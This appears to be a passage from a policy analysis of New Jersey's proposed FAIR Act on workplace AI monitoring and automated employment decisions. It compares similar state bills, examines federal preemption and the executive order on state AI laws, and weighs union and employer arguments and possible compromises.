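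The Rhode Island General Assembly also had a shorter Senate bill with the same title, S2499. Its revised version keeps only the requirements for human review and disclosure when an employer uses monitoring data. It still defines an "impact assessment" but no longer requires one, and it contains no penalties or right to sue. An employer that violated it might therefore face no consequences unless another law imposed them.

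The Massachusetts and Rhode Island definitions of an electronic monitoring tool also closely match one in an earlier New York bill, the New York State Legislature's *A. 8328*. The Massachusetts bill refers to a "section one thousand twelve" that doesn't exist in its seven-section chapter. The reference is probably left over from New York, where bills spell out section numbers that way. The quoted parts of the FAIR Act don't show whether it has the same origin. Its phrase "exclusively or determinatively" differs from the Massachusetts and Rhode Island wording, which bans relying "primarily" on software.

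The New York State Legislature's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2024), another bill to restrict monitoring and automated employment decisions, got through two Assembly committees and reached a third, but expired with the 2023–2024 session. New York does require private employers to tell new employees if they monitor email, phone calls or internet use. Since 2025, the state's form for reporting mass layoffs has also included a question about whether automation contributed to them.

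### Illinois and Colorado

An amendment to Illinois's Human Rights Act, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids employers from using AI in ways that result in discrimination, including by using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. It also requires employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions. Workers must file a charge with the state before they can sue. The warehouse's penalty for long commutes might be unlawful in Illinois if the program used zip codes as a proxy for race. The amendment doesn't limit monitoring or require a human to make decisions.

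Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024, which would have required companies to assess the risk of discrimination from AI used in hiring and other important decisions. Legislators postponed its start to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026. The new version drops the assessments and focuses on telling people when software has influenced a decision and letting them correct their data and ask for human review. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and only the attorney general can enforce it.

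### Federal labor law

Federal law can displace state law on the same matter, which is called preemption. For the FAIR Act, the main preemption risk comes from the National Labor Relations Act (NLRA) of 1935, which governs unions and bargaining at most private companies. The NLRA doesn't list the state laws it displaces, so the Supreme Court has developed two tests. *San Diego Building Trades Council v. Garmon* (1959) generally bars states from regulating conduct that the NLRA even arguably protects or prohibits. A 1976 decision known as *Machinists* bars them from interfering with bargaining tactics that Congress meant to leave to unions and employers.

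Most of the bill is not at risk under either test. States can set minimum standards for all workers, whether or not they have a union. In *Fort Halifax Packing v. Coyne* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a Maine law that required severance pay when a large plant closed. The FAIR Act's rules on off-duty tracking, secret quotas and human review are similar because they would protect union and nonunion workers alike.

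The parts of the bill most at risk of federal preemption are the bans on using monitoring tools to interfere with union activity and on using software to infer union membership. The National Labor Relations Act usually already prohibits spying on organizers, and it has the National Labor Relations Board decide such cases. New Jersey would add its own fines and lawsuits for much the same conduct. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court rejected Wisconsin's attempt to add a penalty for repeated violations of the act.

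If a court struck down these bans, a manager still couldn't lawfully search company chats to find and punish organizers. But workers would have to take their complaint to the federal board, which can order reinstatement and back pay but can't impose fines. A rule aimed at unions would be harder for New Jersey to defend than a general one, such as a ban on searching workers' private messages for any reason unrelated to work.

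The bill's bargaining rules avoid this problem because they apply only to public employers. Rhode Island's H7767 is more exposed to it because it would give workers the right to "bargain over the proposed monitoring" without limiting that right to government jobs.

A successful challenge would probably remove only the provisions that conflict with federal law. Under a general rule in New Jersey, when a court finds part of a statute invalid, the rest remains in force if it can operate independently. The requirement that a person review a dismissal doesn't depend on the ban on monitoring union activity, so it should survive if a court struck down the ban.

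### The executive order on state AI laws

State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025. On 11 December that year, President Donald Trump signed an executive order intended to replace differing state rules with a national policy. The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome. It also told federal agencies to consider withholding some grants, including some broadband funding, from states with such laws.

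An executive order can override state law only if the Constitution or Congress has given the president the power to do so. The Constitution makes federal statutes, treaties and the Constitution itself superior to state law, but an executive order is an instruction from the president to the federal government. Congress has passed no statute giving the president general authority over how companies use AI to manage workers.

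The Justice Department would therefore have to sue New Jersey and persuade a judge that the FAIR Act conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. It could argue that the act burdens interstate trade, since vendors sell the same software across the country. That argument looks weak after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court allowed California to ban the sale of certain pork even though nearly all of it came from other states. The FAIR Act would regulate how employers treat workers in New Jersey, which is a more traditional use of state power.

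Federal pressure can still lead states to change their laws without a court ruling. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI law, and the Justice Department joined the case. Colorado replaced the law the following month. The lawsuit probably wasn't the only reason, since businesses and the governor had wanted changes long before it. But a legislature that expects an expensive lawsuit or the loss of a federal grant may weaken a bill even if the state would probably win in court. The order did not, however, stop California from enacting its four laws nine months later.

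Congress, unlike the president, has the power to override state AI laws. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the ban. Congress has not passed a similar ban since. The executive order asked White House advisers to draft another proposal that would let states regulate their own governments' use of AI. Such an exception could protect the FAIR Act's rules for public jobs and benefits, but federal law could still override its rules for private employers.

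The wording of a federal ban on state AI laws would determine how much of the FAIR Act it blocked. The House's 2025 version covered "automated decision systems" as well as AI, so it would probably have blocked the requirement for a human decision in section 9. The FAIR Act's ban on tracking off-duty workers would have been easier to defend for a GPS device that only records a van's location, because the device makes no decision about the driver. Since the FAIR Act would take effect 18 months after enactment, Congress could pass such a ban before New Jersey employers had to comply.

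## The arguments of unions and employers

On 16 November, union leaders told the Assembly committee about harmful working conditions that they linked to the growing use of AI. One witness objected to time-off-task metrics that "measure every minute", according to Brodner. Business representatives also testified, and disagreed with the union leaders about the bill.

Accounts like these show that a problem exists, but not how many workplaces have it. The same is true of testimony in a New York State Senate (2026) hearing report, in which officials from two unions spoke about surveillance and automated management. The unions represent 145,000 and 150,000 workers, but those figures don't show how many workers are monitored by software.

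Unions praised a bill similar to the FAIR Act at a hearing in Massachusetts, while technology industry representatives urged caution, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Urge Caution on Massachusetts AI, ‘Bossware’ Bills* (2025). Business groups have also argued against other AI bills in New Jersey and New York. Many of their arguments would apply to parts of the FAIR Act, but these groups don't necessarily oppose it.

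Unions also have mixed interests in AI, since some of their members build data centers. Pizarro describes New Jersey politicians as wary of angering the building trades by criticizing data centers. The FAIR Act avoids that conflict because it regulates how employers use software on workers, not where companies build data centers.

### The unions' argument

The unions' general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

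1. Employers choose the systems that monitor and judge workers.
2. Workers bear the losses when those systems make mistakes.
3. Individual workers can't bargain over the systems.
4. The law should therefore set minimum rules.

It is mostly true that employers choose the systems, and this follows from what employment is. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Law* explains that the relationship is unequal from the start because the employer has authority to direct the work. But employers also choose the forklifts and the shift times, and few people think those choices need an outside assessor's report. An employer's choice is a problem only if the employer chooses badly or at someone else's expense.

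Small employers may also have less choice than the argument assumes. A shop with 15 workers might use whatever scheduling program comes with its payroll service, and it can't get the vendor to change the formula. That weakens the case for blaming the shop, but it doesn't give the workers any more control, which is a reason to make the vendor share responsibility.

Wowkanech's main argument at the launch was that workers bear the losses from AI mistakes. FAIR Act NJ adds that more than half of American workers are worried about AI in the workplace, though this doesn't show who bears those losses.

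Mistaken dismissals also cost employers money. In a 2012 review for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, Heather Boushey and Sarah Jane Glynn estimated that replacing a worker who earns less than $50,000 typically costs about a fifth of the worker's annual pay. For a warehouse picker who earns $800 a week, that is $8,320. If the picker is then out of work for 15 weeks, the lost pay is $12,000, before any unemployment benefits. The picker loses more than the warehouse, but the warehouse still has a substantial reason to avoid the mistake.

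That reason should be enough to justify a basic review. Suppose ten of 200 recommended dismissals are mistakes, and a manager spends 15 minutes on each case. At $50 an hour, the review costs $2,500, and it pays for itself if the manager catches one mistake. Employers could therefore argue that they don't need a law to make them check. Unions could answer that managers under pressure skip the check anyway, and that an employer who is eliminating the jobs won't have to replace anyone, so the cost of a mistake falls almost entirely on the worker.

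The premise is stronger for hiring. If a program wrongly rejects 20 of 100 good applicants for ten warehouse jobs, the employer can still fill them all with good people. It loses almost nothing and never learns about the mistake. But other applicants get those jobs, so the rejected applicants' loss is partly someone else's gain. The harm grows if many employers use the same program, because it may reject the same people everywhere.

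Individual workers can't bargain, but a warehouse picker can quit, and employers who treat people badly may have to pay more to attract them. Unions can also negotiate limits on software. *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) draws on a survey that asked unionized workers about their experiences with such contract terms. Employers may ask why the state should set these limits if union contracts can do it.

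One answer is that only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union. Everyone else would have to bargain alone, which is especially hard when a system covers a whole workplace. A picker might accept 50 cents less an hour to avoid the ranking, but the warehouse can't easily leave one person out. Quitting doesn't help much if the next warehouse uses the same software.

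Workers also can't bargain over a system they don't know about. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Workplace artificial intelligence tools* (2026) describes workers as "increasingly left in the dark" about how automated systems monitor and manage them. The bill it analyzes, which two labor organizations sponsored, would require 90 days' written notice. An employer could reply that this argument supports only a notice requirement, and that workers could then decide whether to stay. Whether notice is enough depends on how easily workers could find a job without the same system, and finding one would be harder for most warehouse pickers than for most software engineers.

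**The law should set minimum rules.** Even if the premises are true, they don't show that the FAIR Act's rules are the right ones. Harvard's Center for Labor and a Just Economy argues that workers should be able to appeal consequential automated decisions. Someone could agree and still reject independent assessments, criminal fines or vendor liability.

Minimum rules can also hurt the workers they protect. If complying costs a warehouse $300 per worker each year, it may recover some of the money through smaller raises. Workers would gain overall only if the protection was worth more to them than the pay they lost. Some would also rather be judged by software than by a supervisor. A fast picker whose supervisor dislikes them may want the scan count to decide everything. The bill would let the employer keep the count but not use it in place of the supervisor's decision.

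### What compliance would cost

New Jersey employers already complain about the cost of doing business in the state. At an Assembly hearing on 5 October, Tom Bracken of the New Jersey Chamber of Commerce said that CNBC had ranked the state 50th for business friendliness. Michele Siekerka, who heads the New Jersey Business and Industry Association (NJBIA), said businesses need "predictability and certainty". *Business groups to lawmakers* (Knapp and DeJesus, 2026) reports complaints about taxes, permits and regulation in general, so the hearing doesn't show what either organization thinks of the FAIR Act.

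NJBIA made a more specific argument two weeks later against three other AI bills, on AI-generated content, harmful uses of AI and developer disclosures. Its research analyst, Jack Ramirez, said they would be "detrimental" to small and medium-sized AI companies, according to *Macurdy AI bills draw warnings about costs, rapidly advancing AI models* (Seewald, 2026). Those bills regulate companies that build or supply AI. The FAIR Act would also regulate employers that only use software, so far more small businesses could have to comply.

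Small firms suffer most because the cost of an assessment is largely fixed. A $20,000 assessment would cost a warehouse with 2,000 workers $10 per worker, but a shop with 20 workers $1,000 per worker. The shop would probably go back to a paper schedule and a manager's judgment. Unions might welcome that, but the shop's workers would lose any benefit the software had brought, such as more predictable shifts.

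The $20,000 is only an illustration, and estimates for similar rules vary widely. In 2021, the European Commission studied the likely cost of the EU's AI Act, which treats most software for hiring and managing workers as high risk. It estimated that a supplier would pay €3,000 to €7,500 to verify a high-risk system, and that a business using the system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the law, estimated that a small business deploying such a system could pay up to €400,000. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, whose work supplied some of the underlying figures, disputed that calculation.

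A more useful estimate comes from California's privacy agency, which rewrote its draft rules on automated decisions in May 2025. The agency expected the changes to cut businesses' first-year costs from $834 million to $143 million and to exempt 90% of the businesses originally covered. California's rules differ from New Jersey's, so the dollar amounts don't apply to the FAIR Act. But the estimate suggests that the total cost of such a law depends mainly on how much software it covers, and that the easiest way to reduce the cost is to cover less software, which would protect fewer people.

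Supporters can fairly answer that several of the bill's rules cost almost nothing. An employer can tell pickers their quota in one notice, and it spends nothing by not tracking a van on Saturday. The objection about cost applies mostly to the assessments, the extra staff time for reviews and the risk of lawsuits.

### Whether the bill would cover ordinary software

The employment lawyer Eli Freedberg has argued that a New York bill, S7623, seems to ban employers from using any technology to assess workers' performance and then acting on the result, according to the New York Law Journal's *Good Business Practices or a ‘War on Tech’?*. A law read that broadly would stop a sales manager from checking a spreadsheet before awarding a bonus. Williams's *AI and ‘Bossware’ Targeted by NY Workplace Restrictions Bill* quotes the opposite view, that S7623 bans only "certain high-risk and arguably illegal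 uses of AI", such as union busting or discrimination.

The two descriptions can't both be right, and the same dispute could easily arise over the FAIR Act. Suppose three interviewers rate each applicant, and a spreadsheet averages the ratings and sorts the names. On a broad definition, the spreadsheet is an automated decision system because the employer uses its ranking to judge people. Requiring an independent assessment of an average would waste money. But the 70-point cutoff that rejects warehouse applicants is also simple arithmetic, and exempting all spreadsheets would let an employer avoid the law by moving the cutoff into one.

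The US Chamber of Commerce made the same complaint about a set of New York City AI bills in October. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, warned that broad definitions could capture "routine software tools" and asked the city to regulate clearly defined high-risk uses instead. The Chamber also opposed requiring outside validation before a company could sell or use an AI system, preferring a "risk-based assessment and documentation framework" for high-risk uses.

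Unions could accept much of this without giving up the parts of the bill they care about most, because hiring, discipline and dismissal would count as high-risk under almost any sensible definition. The harder disagreement is about who does the assessment. An employer can document its own system more cheaply than an outsider can, but it also has more reason to overlook a bad result.

### Different rules in each state

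Employers who operate in several states prefer one set of rules. Discussing the three New Jersey AI bills, Ramirez said NJBIA disagreed "with the concept of patchwork" and preferred a uniform federal framework. He warned that companies might stop offering some AI products in New Jersey. Tomkowitz, citing the Chamber's own report, says most New York small businesses are concerned about a patchwork of state AI and privacy laws. That finding doesn't measure what the differences between state laws cost them.

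The UC Berkeley Labor Center counted more than 350 state bills on workplace technology in 2025, according to PYMNTS. At least seven states considered bills this year on disclosing job losses or hiring disruption from AI and automation, and Connecticut enacted one, according to LexisNexis' *AI's Impact on Workplace Remains Focus for State Legislators*. Most bills fail, however, so employers have to follow far fewer rules than legislators propose.

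Companies can also sometimes comply with different states' rules at the same time. A company with warehouses in New Jersey and California could give every worker 60 days' notice of a new system, as the FAIR Act would require, and send California workers the extra letter their state requires after a dismissal. It would need a lawyer to keep track of both sets of rules, but neither state would forbid what the other requires. A company could instead run different versions of its software in different states, as payroll programs already do for minimum wages, overtime and sick leave. A warehouse company that operates only in New Jersey would need to follow only one state's rules.

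Unions can also point out that employers have no federal framework to follow instead. In July, New Jersey acted without one when it banned AI-powered software that helps landlords set rents (Brodner, 2026, *New Jersey bans AI powered rent setting software used by landlords*).

The two sides may mean different things by a national standard. A federal minimum that let states go further, like the federal minimum wage, would protect workers everywhere, but employers would still face different rules in different states. Employers would get uniform rules only from a federal law that stops states from going further. If that law were weak, New Jersey workers could lose protections that their legislature wanted them to have.

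### Whether existing law is enough

In comments on earlier New Jersey bills about hiring software, CCIA (2024), a technology trade group, argued that discrimination is illegal "whether performed by a human" or an automated tool. This is correct, but victims often can't get the evidence to prove discrimination.

The argument is much weaker for the rest of the FAIR Act. No general New Jersey law requires employers to disclose quotas, stop tracking a company van after hours or have a person consider a dismissal. Like most of the country, the state follows at-will employment, under which a private employer can usually dismiss someone for no reason or for any reason that isn't illegal, even a bad one. If a picker loses their job because a scanner logged a broken conveyor belt as idle time, that mistake alone usually doesn't make the dismissal unlawful.

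At-will employment also gives employers a good objection to the bill. A supervisor who fires a picker because of a ranking could owe damages, but would usually break no law by firing the same picker in a bad mood, without looking at any data. The FAIR Act would therefore protect workers more from flawed software than from an unfair boss, and it might encourage managers to ignore useful data.

A union could respond that unfair bosses are a reason for more protection. Many union contracts require just cause for any dismissal, whether or not software played a part. Starting with software also makes practical sense, because one flawed program can affect many people. But a legislator who accepts at-will employment in general should want evidence that software is a worse problem than unfair bosses, and the research on hiring suggests that it sometimes isn't.

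### Where the two sides could compromise

An exemption for small employers would answer much of the objection about cost. Based on national figures, exempting firms with fewer than 100 employees would spare about 98% of employers and still cover roughly two-thirds of private-sector workers. But the third left out is a lot of people, and they are less likely to have a union. Legislators could exempt small firms only from the independent assessment and keep the rules that cost little to follow, such as those on off-duty monitoring and secret quotas, for all employers.

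They could also let a vendor pay for one assessment that all its customers use. If a $20,000 assessment served 400 employers, it would cost $50 per employer. The warehouse would still need to check the selection rates for its own applicants after a few months of use.

Legislators could narrow the definitions by exempting software based on what it does rather than what kind of program it is. Payroll clocks, spam filters and shared calendars could be exempt unless the employer used them to rank workers or decide whom to hire, discipline or dismiss. The spreadsheet that averages interviewers' ratings could also be exempt because people supplied every judgment in it, but one that subtracts points for distance would not qualify.

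Employers could get more certainty if the labor department published a standard assessment form well before the law took effect. The US Chamber made a similar request to New York City, arguing that businesses need clear standards before enforcement begins. New Jersey's 18-month delay might be long enough, but only if the department finished the form early. If the law couldn't take effect until the form was ready, opponents would have a reason to delay the form, so the bill would also need a final date for the law to take effect.

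Unions would probably find it easy to accept a period for employers to correct harmless paperwork mistakes. The right to sue is harder to settle because it matters most to both sides. Legislators could require workers to notify the labor commissioner first and let them sue if the commissioner doesn't act within, say, 60 days. California uses a similar procedure for lawsuits under its Private Attorneys General Act. This requirement would give the state a chance to settle simple cases cheaply, but a dismissed worker would wait two more months for a remedy, and an understaffed department might not act in that time.
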